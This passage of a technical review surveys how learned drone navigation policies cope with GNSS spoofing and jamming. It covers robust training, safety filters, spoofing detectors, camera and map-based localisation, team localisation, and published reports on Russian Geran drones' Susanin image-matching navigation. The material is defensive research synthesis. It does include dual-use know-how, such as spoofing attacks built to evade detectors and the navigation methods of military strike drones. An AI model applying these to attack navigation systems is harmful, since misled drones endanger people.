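The second attack was designed to lure the drone towards obstacles. When the drone is near an obstacle, the attack gradually shifts its reported position away from the obstacle by up to 8 metres, so the drone appears to have more room than it does. Most policies still reached the goal. The adapted policy earned the highest rewards, and its median flight took up to 22% fewer steps than that of the best other robust method.

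The researchers also compared the drone's apparent clearance from obstacles with its true clearance. The difference was smallest for the adapted policy, and they interpret this as a more accurate internal picture of the risk. But the attacker creates that difference only near obstacles, so a smaller difference may mean that the drone spent less time close to them.

The tests were also not completely independent of the training. Panda and colleagues compared policies from three stages and kept the one that avoided conflicts best. Their published comparison uses a constant spoofing offset, so they apparently chose the final policy partly by how it performed under spoofing, although they had not trained it with spoofing.

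A more serious problem lies in the mathematical guarantee, which states that performance under a new attack stays close to performance in training if the temporal-difference errors stay similar. The proof assumes that similar errors imply similar movements of the drone, but the rule it cites shows only that similar movements imply similar errors. Two attacks can therefore produce the same errors and still send the drone to different places. This is likely when the false position changes smoothly, because the value network then receives a normal-looking sequence of observations.

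### How the three tests compare

| Study | False observations in training | False positions in the tests | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zongo and colleagues | Worst table by formula, at random steps | The same kind, at rates up to and above those in training | Near mid-air collisions |
| *ARMOR* | Errors in GPS and four other sensors | GPS drift, slow GPS attacks, and GPS attacks on a version trained only on gyroscope attacks | Ending within 5 m of the goal; crashes |
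| Panda and colleagues | Gradient-based errors of growing strength | A constant offset, and an offset that grows near obstacles | Reaching the goal in 500 steps; flight time |

All three experiments were simulations, and their tasks and measures differ too much to rank the methods by score. *ARMOR* provides the most relevant evidence on drag-off attacks because the error in its slow attacks builds up over time. The luring attack by Panda and colleagues also builds up gradually, but it acts only near obstacles. Zongo and colleagues measured safety between aircraft most directly but did not test a persistent attack.

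None of the three papers compares its robust policy with one trained to ignore satellite positions. Spoofing cannot mislead such a policy, so the comparison would show whether a possibly false position is still worth using. In the *ARMOR* task, a policy that navigated from the other sensors might do nearly as well under attack as the robust one. The drones of Zongo and colleagues have no such alternative, because GPS is their only source for their neighbours' positions.

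## Correcting a policy's inputs or actions without retraining

A developer who has already tested a policy may not want to change it. Software around the policy can protect it instead. *Observation filtering* changes the inputs before the policy chooses an action, while *action filtering* replaces the chosen action if it looks unsafe.

Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, compared observation filtering with action filtering in simulated drone traffic, using a policy trained only on accurate positions. As in the same group's work on robust training, the drones follow fixed routes and slow down, speed up or hold their speed once a second. Observation filtering prevented about nine in ten near mid-air collisions, while action filtering made no measurable difference.

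### One worst-case estimate, two uses

The experiment sets a degradation level *R* between 0 and 1. Reported positions are wrong by up to *R* × 60 metres in each coordinate, and reported speeds by up to *R* × 2 m/s. Headings stay correct because the drones get them from magnetometers and inertial sensors. A drone in flight does not know *R*, so the designer chooses an assumed level, *R*max. If *R*max is at least *R*, each drone's true position lies within *δ* = *R*max × 60 metres of the reported one in each coordinate.

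Both filters look for the most dangerous arrangement of two drones within these limits. They measure danger with a safety function, which engineers call a *control barrier function*:

*h* = ( |*r*|² − *D*² ) + *α* · ( *r* · *v* )

Here *r* is the position of one drone relative to the other, *v* is their relative velocity, *D* is the 100-metre safety distance, and *α* is a weight in seconds. The first part is positive when the drones are more than 100 metres apart, and the second is negative when they are getting closer. A negative *h* counts as unsafe.

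To estimate the worst case, a formula moves the two drones, *i* and *j*, towards each other along each axis:

*xᵢ*(worst) = *xᵢ* − *δ* · sign(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*)

*xⱼ*(worst) = *xⱼ* + *δ* · sign(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*)

A similar formula adjusts the speeds so that the drones close as fast as the limits allow.

The observation filter puts these positions and speeds into the policy's observation and uses whatever action the policy returns. The action filter instead predicts *h* one second ahead for each of the three possible actions, starting from the worst case. It permits an action only if

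*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *γ*) · *h*(now), with *γ* = 0.2

The safety margin can therefore shrink by at most a fifth per second. If *h* starts positive and the condition holds at every step, *h* never becomes negative. When the policy's action violates the condition, the filter substitutes the nearest action that meets it. If no action does, the filter chooses the one with the highest predicted *h*.

### A worked example

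Suppose *R*max is 0.7 and *α* is 5 seconds, so *δ* = 0.7 × 60 = 42 metres. One drone follows another due east. They appear to be 200 metres apart and closing at 5 m/s. Both filters move each drone 42 metres towards the other, which leaves a gap of 200 − 84 = 116 metres. They also change each speed by 1.4 m/s, which raises the closing speed to 7.8 m/s.

*h*(reported) = 200² − 100² − 5 × 200 × 5 = 25,000

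*h*(worst case) = 116² − 100² − 5 × 116 × 7.8 = −1,068

The encounter looks safe as reported but unsafe in the worst case. For the rear drone, the action filter now requires a next value of at least 0.8 × (−1,068) = −854. Slowing down gives about −627 and holding speed gives about −2,513, so the filter makes the drone slow down. The observation filter instead gives the policy the 116-metre gap and the higher closing speed, and the policy chooses the response.

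The simulated attack makes drones appear farther apart than they are. At *R* = 0.7, two drones 116 metres apart can appear 200 metres apart, and the observation filter restores the true distance. If the signal is accurate, the filter still applies the same correction, so two drones 200 metres apart appear 116 metres apart and the policy reacts to a danger that does not exist.

### Results

Zongo and Wei ran 100 episodes per setting, with about 65 drones in each. With *R*max = 0.7 and *α* = 5 seconds, they counted these near mid-air collisions per episode:

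| Degradation *R* | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Reported mean | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average minimum separation also rose, from 250 to 375 metres.

With an accurate signal, however, the filter raised the number of near mid-air collisions from two in 100 episodes to eight in 100. If these events were independent, chance alone would split the ten at least this unevenly about 11% of the time. The increase is probably real, though, because an *R*max of 1.0 also raised the rate when the signal was accurate.

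The worst-case formula may be partly responsible. If two drones appear less than 84 metres apart along an axis, moving each 42 metres toward the other reverses their order. For example, a drone 80 metres east and 80 metres north of its follower is 113 metres ahead, but the formula puts it 4 metres behind on both axes. The follower might then speed up when it should slow down.

The choice of *R*max matters too. At 0.1, the observation filter gave little protection once *R* reached 0.25.

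Action filtering did no better than no filter at any *R*max. At values up to 0.7, the filter changed relatively few actions. At 1.0 and low degradation, it changed nearly all of them, but safety still did not improve. At least one permitted action almost always existed, so a lack of options does not explain the result. With *R*max at 0.7, the filter performed best when the weight *α* was 1 second, the smallest value tested, and worse than no filter when it was 20 seconds. A better choice of weight might therefore have shown some benefit.

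### Why changing the inputs worked better

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the methods' time horizons. The action filter checks a single second, but the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds. Overriding one action can disrupt the whole sequence, while correcting the observation leaves it intact. Consistent with this, the observation filter worked about equally well at every *α* from 1 to 20 seconds.

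They designed their safety function by hand, added it to a policy that had trained without it, and could correct the policy only with three coarse actions, so they do not conclude that action filtering is useless in general. Training a safety function together with the policy might work better.

The experiment also favoured observation filtering, because the attack made drones look farther apart and the filter reduced the apparent gaps. An attack that made distant drones look close would probably cause unnecessary braking, and the filter would make this worse. Zongo and Wei did not measure how much the filter's extra caution delays flights. They also did not test the filter with robust training, though they expect the two to complement each other.

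### What the formal guarantee covers

Zongo and Wei point out that only action filtering offers a formal guarantee. It checks every action the policy outputs against the safety condition. The safety of observation filtering depends on how the policy responds to the corrected input, and nobody has proved that it responds well. A regulator that requires proof might therefore prefer action filtering despite its weaker results.

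The guarantee holds only if the assumed limit covers the real position error, a permitted action exists at every step, and the one-second prediction is right. The prediction here assumes that the neighbour holds its speed, although the neighbour is choosing its own action at the same time. Near mid-air collisions continued even at *R*max = 1.0, which covers every position error in the experiment, so at least one of the other conditions must have failed.

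Other work gives firmer guarantees for a single system whose exact state is unknown. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that a controller can keep the true state safe using only an estimate, if the estimation error stays within a known bound. An attacker may push the error past that bound. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) describes how a sensor attack can deactivate a safety filter without setting off an alarm. It derives a test that engineers can run in advance to check whether the normal error bound would still hold under attack.

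### Why near mid-air collisions were rarer than in the training study

Even without a filter, near mid-air collisions were far rarer in the filtering study than in the robust-training study by Zongo and colleagues. The rates are not comparable, because *R* has a different meaning in each study. In the training study, *R* is the probability that an observation is false, with errors of up to 60 metres per coordinate. In the filtering study, *R* scales the size of the error, so at *R* = 0.25 every observation is wrong by at most 15 metres per coordinate. These smaller, steadier errors probably change fewer of the policy's actions.

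This cannot be the whole explanation, because near *R* = 1 both models produce full-sized errors at almost every step. The attacks also differ. The training study's attack lowered the estimated value and corrupted headings, while the filtering study's left headings correct and hid danger by making drones look farther apart. Differences in traffic or the trained policies may also have contributed.

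### When there is no position to correct

The two filters need a reported position and a limit on its error, and strong jamming can remove both. If the software replaces two drones' positions with zeros, they appear to be in the same place. The sign of zero is zero, so the formula leaves both positions unchanged and the policy receives a meaningless observation. If the software repeats the last position instead, a drone flying at 20 m/s leaves the 42-metre range in about two seconds.

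Dead reckoning gives the filter more time, and a designer could widen the assumed limit on position error as the outage continues. But according to the drift formula for an industrial-grade inertial sensor, each drone's error reaches about 250 metres after a little over two minutes. A neighbour that appears 500 metres away could then be right alongside, so the filter can no longer separate dangerous encounters from harmless ones within the policy's 500-metre observation range. The drone then needs another source of position.

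### Switching after an alarm

Another approach, called the *Simplex architecture*, lets the policy run until a detector raises an alarm, then switches to another controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes its parts as a high-performance learned controller, a monitor, a verified safe controller and a mechanism for switching between the controllers.

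*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that descends towards the ground because its false GPS altitude is too high. After the alarm, a recovery controller ignores the false altitude and uses altitudes predicted from a physical model to bring the drone back up to a safe height. The existing method needs a list of safe destinations before the flight.

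A receiver's own monitor can miss even jamming. In tests reported in *JaGNet* (2025), the receiver's monitor flagged only 3.7% to 6.9% of the time windows affected by one type of jamming. The study's learned detector flagged all of them and raised false alarms in at most 1% of windows. At a 1% rate, software that checked one window per second would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds on average.

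Waiting for several warnings in a row reduces false alarms but delays real ones. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, the fastest detectors raised notably more false alarms, and a detector that caught more of the spoofing took much longer. The study's own detector, which waits for a persistent warning, missed one attack in a second dataset.

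If the alarm comes late, the policy steers by the false position until then, and the recovery controller may start from an estimate that is already wrong. Dead reckoning then carries that error forward. Software can avoid this by returning to an estimate it stored before the attack, if its records go back far enough.

A false alarm makes the vehicle discard an accurate position fix. If the vehicle responds by landing, the mission ends. An enemy who learns what triggers the alarm could set it off deliberately. False alarms do less harm when a backup policy can continue the mission.

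### Alarms based on the policy's own values

In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2025) built a detector from the value network that had helped train the policy. In their simulator, the estimated value rose towards zero as the drone neared its goal on a normal flight, but stayed low under spoofing. At each step, the detector calculates the most probable time since the pattern of values last changed and raises an alarm if that time is short.

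The detector's accuracy was close to perfect across 20 test flights. Two simpler detectors often raised the alarm late or not at all, and a neural network trained on normal flights raised more false alarms. Every attack was of the same kind, dragging the reported position to a fixed point over 50 steps. Panda and Guo left switching to other sensors for future work.

A missed alarm can cause a mission to fail. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) searched for spoofing attacks that do as much harm as possible while looking normal to the state estimator. In simulation, these attacks cut mission success from about 98% to 28–29%. A learned detector that had caught nearly every conventional attack raised an alarm on only 10% to 15% of these flights. Even a perfect backup policy that relied on this detector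 would have taken over on at most 15 flights in 100.

### Choosing among several policies

A controller can switch policies without waiting for a yes-or-no alarm. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) describes a switch that chooses among an ordinary policy and several robust ones, each trained against an adversary of a different strength. The switch keeps a running score of each policy's successes and failures. At each step, it draws a random number for each policy from a probability distribution based on that policy's score, then uses the policy with the highest number. A policy's score improves when an attack changes its value estimates less than those of the others, and older results gradually count for less.

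In simulation, this method produced shorter routes and more conflict-free flights than fixed robust policies did. It has no single alarm, but its scores take time to adjust to a new attack, which has the same effect as a late alarm, and it occasionally uses a worse policy, as a false alarm would cause it to do.

The scoring compares values calculated from true and false observations, but a spoofed drone has only the false ones. A real system would need a substitute for the true values, such as records of normal flights.

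### A learned controller that runs all the time

*Learn-to-Recover* (2020), by Fei, Tu and colleagues, describes an earlier system that needs no alarm. Its network runs continuously beside a drone's existing flight controller and adds a correction to each of the four motor commands. The researchers trained it in a simulator with corrupted sensor or motor signals, but left a quarter of the practice flights free of attacks so that the network would learn not to disturb normal flight. This design avoids late and false alarms, but the network may still make unnecessary corrections.

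The position tests corrupted one horizontal coordinate of a simulated drone for ten seconds. With a constant error of half a metre, the drone's typical distance from its target along that axis was 7 cm under the learned system, compared with 48 cm under a system that detects and diagnoses faults and 136 cm under a robust conventional controller. When the coordinate read zero throughout, the learned system did worse than the other two, at 13 cm compared with 3 cm and 2 cm. The zero reading probably did little harm because it meant that the drone was exactly on target.

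The network could use the drone's tilt and motion to make up for the bad coordinate. However, Fei and colleagues state that no controller can hold a position accurately without position feedback. In real flights, they tested attacks on a motor and a gyroscope while indoor cameras supplied the drone's position.

Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) later compared Learn-to-Recover with their own system, SpecGuard, on simulated missions lasting one to five minutes. Under slow attacks on various sensors, Learn-to-Recover completed 17% of missions and SpecGuard completed 90%. SpecGuard rebuilds the corrupted readings from earlier data and the remaining sensors, and a learned recovery policy flies the vehicle.

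The researchers also compared a recovery policy that takes over after an alarm with one that flies the whole mission. The alarm-triggered policy trained in about 5 hours instead of 20. Under slow attacks, it failed to prevent 14.8% of the violations of mission rules, such as altitude limits, that the attacks were meant to cause, compared with 18.7% for the full-mission policy. When the researchers triggered false alarms on 500 simulated flights without attacks, the recovery policy broke no rules. A late alarm is more serious for this system, because it relies on the detector to keep corrupted readings out of its stored data. The researchers did not measure how often the detector was late.

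When Dash and colleagues rebuilt the readings but kept the vehicle's original controller, only 46% of missions succeeded, compared with 92% when the recovery policy flew. This seems to conflict with the success of observation filtering, but the controllers differed. Dash and colleagues used a conventional controller that tends to overreact under attack, while Zongo and Wei's policy had already learned to handle close encounters, so it could make good use of a corrected observation.

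## Replacing the satellite position with another estimate

Developers can give the drone another source of position instead of retraining the policy for long outages. In the state estimator's correction step, the measured position *z* comes from a camera or a map instead of the satellite receiver, and *R* describes the error of the new source. The policy still receives coordinates in the same form.

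Replacing the satellite position with another estimate reduces the information loss and keeps the autopilot from landing the drone for lack of a valid position. Earlier tests of the policy stay relevant if the new estimate is accurate enough and its errors resemble those in training. The approach's main weakness is that position estimates from cameras and maps have different errors from those of satellite receivers.

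### Measuring motion with a camera

*Visual odometry* compares successive camera images and calculates how far the vehicle moved between them. Suppose a camera looks straight down from height *h* and has a focal length of *f* pixels. If a point on the ground shifts by *n* pixels between two images, the drone has moved

*d* = *h* · *n* / *f*

At a height of 100 metres and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 10 pixels in the image corresponds to one metre of motion. The system needs the height, a second camera or an inertial sensor to convert pixels into metres. *Visual-inertial odometry* combines a camera with an inertial sensor.

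The error in visual odometry grows mainly with the distance flown. If the assumed height is 2% too large, the estimated position is off by 20 metres after a kilometre. A heading error of one degree adds about 17 metres of sideways error over the same distance. These errors are far smaller than the drift of a cheap inertial sensor alone, which keeps growing even when the drone hovers. Visual odometry only measures motion from a starting point, so the drone also needs its initial position and heading.

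### Matching measurements to a map

*Image matching* compares the camera's view of the ground with stored images whose coordinates are known. Each correct match gives a new position, so errors do not build up from one match to the next. A false match can be wrong by kilometres and still look like a normal position, much like a spoofed satellite position.

*Terrain matching* uses the height of the ground instead of its appearance. The vehicle subtracts its height above the ground, measured by radar, from its altitude above sea level, and looks for the resulting series of ground heights on an elevation map. *Magnetic matching* compares small local variations in the Earth's magnetic field, which come mostly from rocks in the crust, with a magnetic map. The vehicle's steel and electric currents disturb the measurement.

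| Method | What it needs | How the error behaves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual odometry | Camera, a source of scale, known start | Grows with distance | Darkness, fog, water, bare snow or sand |
| Image matching | Camera, stored images of the area | Small after a correct match, possibly huge after a false one | The same places, and ground that has changed |
| Terrain matching | Height sensors, elevation map | As for image matching | Flat ground, water |
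| Magnetic matching | Magnetometer, detailed magnetic map | As for image matching, but usually less precise | Unsurveyed areas, areas with little variation |

Engineers often combine these methods, with odometry or inertial sensors covering the gaps between matches.

### Steering by an outdated map

In *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation*, Gao, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether image matching alone can guide a drone to a goal. Their simulated drone starts at an unknown position on an outdated map, knows the coordinates of its goal, and has a downward-facing camera. It receives no motion measurements from inertial sensors or visual odometry, and its navigation software has not been trained for the task.

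The method is a *particle filter*, which represents the drone's possible positions by many weighted points, or particles:

1. Before the flight, the software cuts the map into overlapping tiles. An existing neural network, AnyLoc, converts each tile into a *descriptor*, a list of numbers that is similar for images of the same place.
2. At the start, the filter spreads its particles over the whole map.
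3. After each movement, it shifts every particle by the commanded motion plus a random error.
4. It compares the new camera image with the tiles and changes each particle's weight according to how well its tile matches.
5. It takes the weighted average of the particles as the drone's position and steers from there straight towards the goal.

In the fourth step, the filter multiplies a particle's weight by

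*L* = exp( *γ* · [ *s* − *s*(best) ] )

where *s* is the similarity between the camera image and the particle's tile, *s*(best) is the highest similarity of any tile, and *γ* sets how strongly similarity counts. Suppose *γ* is 20 and two places have similarities of 0.80 and 0.75. One image then favours the first place by a factor of e¹, or 2.7. Five such images favour it by about 150 to 1. If the two places look alike, their weights stay nearly equal and the filter keeps both possibilities.

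The researchers used two sets of images. The first covers 100 areas of Switzerland, each one kilometre square, photographed usually about three years apart. One year's image serves as the map and another year's as the ground below the drone. Each camera view covers about 51 by 51 metres, and the drone moves about 26 metres between views. The second set, xBD, pairs satellite images from before and after natural disasters, so many buildings on the map no longer exist.

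A run succeeds if the drone reaches the goal area without leaving the map or flying more than twice the straight-line distance. The success rates, with 95% margins, were:

| Method | Swiss maps (mild change) | Disaster maps (severe change) |
|---|---|---|
| Particle filter | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.07 |
| DDPG (learned) | 0.76 ± 0.07 | 0.34 ± 0.07 |
| Double DQN (learned) | 0.74 ± 0.07 | 0.36 ± 0.07 |
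| SLAM+A* | 0.51 ± 0.08 | 0.08 ± 0.04 |

The particle filter's successful flights were also nearly direct. On the Swiss maps, the straight-line distance averaged about 97% of the distance flown, a figure calculated from the published success rate and path score.

SLAM+A*, a conventional pipeline that estimates a position and plans a route from it, did worst even though it had visual odometry, which the particle filter lacked. It sets its starting position from the first image and then keeps a single estimate. When buildings have disappeared, image matching can return a wrong position with high confidence, and the pipeline has no other estimate to compare it with.

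### When the position estimate sharpens

Gao and colleagues also prove a theorem about how quickly the filter can rule out wrong positions. It depends on a margin:

margin = distinctiveness − staleness

*Distinctiveness* measures how badly the map at a wrong position predicts the camera's view. *Staleness* measures how badly the map at the true position predicts it because the ground has changed. Both are Kullback-Leibler divergences, which the penalties in robust training also use. On average, an image supplies evidence for the true position only where distinctiveness exceeds staleness.

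If the margin is positive everywhere along the route, the number of images needed is at most proportional to 1/margin². For example, if distinctiveness is 0.5 and staleness rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the margin halves from 0.2 to 0.1 and the upper bound on the number of images quadruples. If staleness rises above 0.5, new images favour the wrong position on average, so flying longer over the same kind of ground makes the estimate worse.

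A second result is that no route can improve the position estimate faster than the most distinctive terrain within reach allows, because the drone can choose where it flies but cannot change how distinctive the terrain is. A detour may help if the direct route crosses open water and a detailed coastline lies nearby, but it gains little where the terrain is equally distinctive everywhere.

Gao and colleagues added four common techniques to the filter, including detours to more distinctive ground, but none clearly raised the success rate. On the Swiss maps, removing the detours improved a score that combines success with flight time from 0.69 to 0.86. They attribute this to a margin that varies little within each map, but they illustrate the margin only on an artificial map.

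The theorem also assumes open space without obstacles and a filter whose random errors match the drone's real ones. An unexpected steady wind would violate the second assumption. The theorem gives no guarantee for the period before the estimate sharpens. If the filter puts half the weight on one hill and half on another, the average lies in the valley between them, and the drone steers as if it were there, though it almost certainly is not. In the experiment this only lengthened the flight, but near obstacles it could cause a crash.

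### How fair the comparison with learned policies is

The particle filter's lead is too large to be luck in the test runs, since the 95% ranges do not overlap on either set of maps. But the experiment tests position-finding more than learned control. There are no obstacles, so once the position is known, the best action is to fly straight at the goal. A one-line formula gives that action, so the experiment cannot show an advantage for a learned policy.

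Memory may explain much of the difference. The filter combines evidence from every image since the start. Double DQN and DDPG date from about 2015, and their standard versions act only on the current observation. The policies received visual localisation features and information about the goal. If those features described only the latest image, the policies could not use earlier images to tell two similar fields apart. A recurrent policy, like the one in the image-goal experiment by Nascivera and colleagues, would be a stronger baseline.

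Gao and colleagues also trained the learned policies for each environment, so the policies' lower scores on the disaster maps do not measure what happens to an unadapted policy. Testing that would require freezing a policy trained with satellite positions and replacing its position input with the filter's estimate, which they did not do. Weilheimer's 2025 thesis, *Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning for GPS-Denied Navigation*, comes closer. In it, a simulated drone that has lost GPS estimates its position by comparing its view with an old reference map and passes the estimate to a policy network. However, that network is part of the learning system rather than a finished policy given a new input.

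Both the filter and the learned policies faced easier conditions than a real drone would. Their camera views were pieces cut from aerial and satellite photographs, without tilt, motion blur or changes in height. The views also lined up with the map, whereas a real drone would have to know its heading or search over possible rotations.

### Planning a route past landmarks

Detours can be worthwhile when position fixes are available only in a few places. Mundane, Mishra and PB (2026), in *Optimal Path Planning with Localization constraints*, wrote a route planner for a drone that uses dead reckoning and corrects its position near known landmarks such as cell towers. For each possible stretch of route, the planner runs a Kalman filter in advance and rejects the stretch if

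variance in *x* + variance in *y* > chosen limit

at any point. It then finds the shortest route among those that remain. The guarantee that this route is the shortest depends on treating two arrivals at the same place with different uncertainty as separate cases. A longer route may arrive with a better position and be the only one that can continue.

In one simulated example, the start and goal were about 122 metres apart and the limit was 15 m², which corresponds to a typical error of about 3.9 metres. The planner found a route of 128 metres, 5% longer than the straight line. Two planners based on random sampling found routes of 133 and 198 metres. With a stricter limit of 6 m², all three planners usually failed when landmarks were scarce and nearly always succeeded at the highest landmark density tested.

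This result is compatible with the failure of detours in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, because the drone here can find its position only near a landmark, so its choice of route matters a great deal. The planner can also work with an unchanged policy by passing it a series of intermediate goals. However, all the tests were simulations and assumed that the landmarks' locations were known. Cell towers in a war zone may be destroyed or switched off.

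### A learned policy on visual odometry outdoors

Dutta and colleagues used a learned policy to fly a real drone with two different sources of position. The policy receives the offset to the goal, the drone's rotation rates, the difference between its heading and the direction of the goal, and a depth image. They trained it only in simulation, with random noise of about 2% on the position measurements, then installed it without further training on a 6.3 kg drone, more than eight times the weight of the simulated one.

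In 18 flights, the drone got its position from visual-inertial odometry. The goal was typically 25 metres ahead, behind a few pillars, and the drone took about nine seconds to reach it. In six more flights, the drone got its position from satellite navigation.

| Position source | Flights | Successes by the drone's own position | Average true distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-inertial odometry | 18 | 18 | 2.27 m |
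| Satellite navigation | 6 | 6 | 0.81 m |

A flight counted as a success if it stopped within one metre of the goal according to the device that supplied the policy's position. The researchers flew each of nine arrangements twice with odometry, and the average miss for each pair, measured by tape, was between 1.40 and 2.80 metres. At least 9 of the 18 flights counted as successes, one or more in each pair, therefore stopped more than a metre from the goal.

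The odometry drifted by up to 3 metres, which is 12% of a 25-metre flight and well above the 2% noise in training. The drone still avoided the pillars in all 18 flights, but with so few flights the true collision rate could be as high as about 15%. The accuracy comparison is also imperfect, because all the satellite flights were in a courtyard and 12 of the odometry flights were in an open field.

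Even so, these flights are direct evidence that a learned policy can tolerate a substitute position that is worse than the one it trained with. The policy flew competently to a slightly wrong place, so most of the harm appears to come from lost information, which retraining on the same sensors could hardly have corrected.

### How close the substitute has to be

The policy tolerated the drift partly because it used position only to find the direction of the goal. If the position is wrong by *e* and the goal is a distance *d* away, the error in that direction is at most

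*θ* = arcsin( *e* / *d* )

A 3-metre position error changes the calculated direction to the destination by at most 7 degrees at a distance of 25 metres, but by up to 37 degrees at 5 metres. A substitute position can therefore be accurate enough for most of a flight but not for the last few metres.

The source of the obstacle data matters just as much. Dutta and colleagues' drone measured obstacles with its camera, so a wrong position did not change where the policy placed them relative to the drone. In Panda and colleagues' spoofing tests, the false position shifted both the obstacles and the goal. A policy that takes its obstacles from a stored map would need a much more accurate substitute for the satellite position than one that senses them directly.

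How the error changes over time determines whether the input resembles the training data. Slow drift does, because it produces smooth coordinates that match the reported speed. A map match after a long gap may move the position by 50 metres at once. For a policy that acts 12 times a second, that jump implies a speed of 600 m/s, and a recurrent policy may react badly. The estimator can avoid this by spreading the correction over ten seconds, which adds only 5 m/s to the apparent speed but leaves the position wrong for longer.

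Retraining is probably unnecessary if the task tolerates the usual error of the substitute position estimate and the estimator keeps the coordinates smooth. It is more useful when the substitute often disappears or makes false matches, because the policy needs to learn how to act during those failures. The outdoor flights do not show how a policy performs over many kilometres. If drift stayed at 12% of the distance flown, a pessimistic assumption, it would reach 120 metres after one kilometre.

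### What Russia and Ukraine have fielded

Russia now uses image matching on Geran-4 and Geran-5 long-range attack drones, according to Ukrainian officials cited in NV's *Russia equips Geran drones with optical navigation resistant to GPS jamming*. Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, published details of the system, called Susanin, on 5 October 2026. Susanin compares images from an onboard sensor with reference images stored in the drone's computer, and on the Geran-4 it works alongside satellite and inertial navigation. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said separately that ordinary Google images are enough for basic orientation and that Russia had already used similar technology on the smaller Molniya, V2U and Lancet drones.

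Russian accounts broadly agree. *БПЛА "Герань" получила систему навигации "Сусанин"* (Есина, 2026), published in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, cites military channels that describe the same comparison with a preloaded map and say it resembles the system on the Kh-101 cruise missile.

Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*, gives more detail, some of it from Russian Telegram channels. The drone tries to match images at planned checkpoints. If a match fails, it continues on inertial navigation to the next checkpoint. Over cities the system looks for straight lines and sharp contrasts, and over plains for roads, power lines and riverbeds. In hills, image matching is mainly a backup. Mission planners treat water, steppe and desert as dead zones and schedule corrections only at their edges, if at all. The theorem by Gao and colleagues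 predicts little or no useful evidence in these zones. Kryzhanivska adds that terrain matching works better in darkness and bad weather, while image matching works better over flat ground and cities.

Accounts of Susanin's accuracy conflict. Russian sources cited by Kryzhanivska put it at a few metres. Beskrestnov, quoted in 24 Канал's *Не реагує на РЕБ* on 3 December, called the system imperfect and inaccurate. Each side has a reason to promote its version, and neither has published measurements.

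Camera navigation may also be possible at night. Kryzhanivska describes Susanin as mainly a daytime system, but the unit that HUR examined had a dual-band camera. In *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (2026), Stanovych reports a Ukrainian presidential adviser's warning that mass night attacks by camera-guided drones might force Ukraine to turn off lights on roads and highways. Lit roads could serve as landmarks. Outdated maps may be a smaller problem too, since Russian drones photograph Ukrainian territory almost every day, according to h.ua's *Росія розробляє оптичну та магнітну навігацію для дронів і ракет* (2026).

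The magnetometers on Geran drones help correct heading, which is a more modest purpose than magnetic matching. *ГУР показало нову версію «Герані-4»* (2026) reports HUR's finding that a unit with an American-made magnetometer works with the Geran-4's inertial system to reduce gyroscope drift. Militarnyi's *Russia Equips Geran Drones With Magnetometers for Improved Navigation* (2026) cites Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, who reported such sensors in the drones' tails and fins. Militarnyi compares them to an electronic compass, which limits heading error but does not give a position. Russia is still studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, according to the adviser in Stanovych's report. h.ua notes that this would first require large amounts of magnetometer data.

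It is unclear how much of the Russian system is learned. 24 Канал attributes the Geran-5's navigation without GPS to a built-in AI module, but the image correlation that HUR describes does not require a neural network. None of these accounts mentions a learned policy that chooses the drone's actions.

Valle (2026) reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, that Ukrainian pilots still fly the drones manually, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. This guidance needs no substitute for the satellite position because the drone steers towards something its camera can see. It can also keep working if jamming cuts the pilot's radio link during the final approach, but the pilot must first bring the drone within sight of the target.

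## Sharing position among vehicles in a team

A vehicle that has lost satellite navigation may have a teammate that still has it, or one that has just matched its camera image to a map. If the vehicle can measure where that teammate is relative to itself, it can calculate its own coordinates from the teammate's. The policy can stay unchanged, as it can when the position comes from a camera or map.

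### Placing one vehicle from another

Suppose drone A is 1,000 metres east and 2,000 metres north of a reference point and sends these coordinates by radio to drone B, which has no satellite position. B measures a range *r* of 500 metres to A and a bearing *β* of 53.1 degrees clockwise from north. Then

*x*(B) = *x*(A) − *r* · ( sin *β*, cos *β* ) = (1,000, 2,000) − (400, 300) = (600, 1,700)

B is therefore 600 metres east and 1,700 metres north of the reference point.

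B's calculated position is most sensitive to errors in the bearing. B's camera or radar measures the angle from B's nose, so B has to add its heading to get the bearing from north. The measurement model in *Resilient and consistent multirobot cooperative localization with covariance intersection* (2021) includes the same step, as a rotation by the observer's heading. A heading error of 5 degrees moves B's calculated position by 2 × 500 × sin 2.5°, or about 44 metres, while a range error of one metre moves it by one metre. Any error in A's position also carries over in full to B's.

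The vehicles need a common heading reference, which magnetometers can provide without satellites or radio. Suppose vehicle B measures the distance to vehicle A as 500 metres, and A's direction relative to its own front. If B does not know its heading, it could be anywhere on a circle of radius 500 metres around A, because at each point on the circle some heading would fit the measurement. B also could not usefully report a tank 300 metres ahead, because its teammates would not know which direction "ahead" was.

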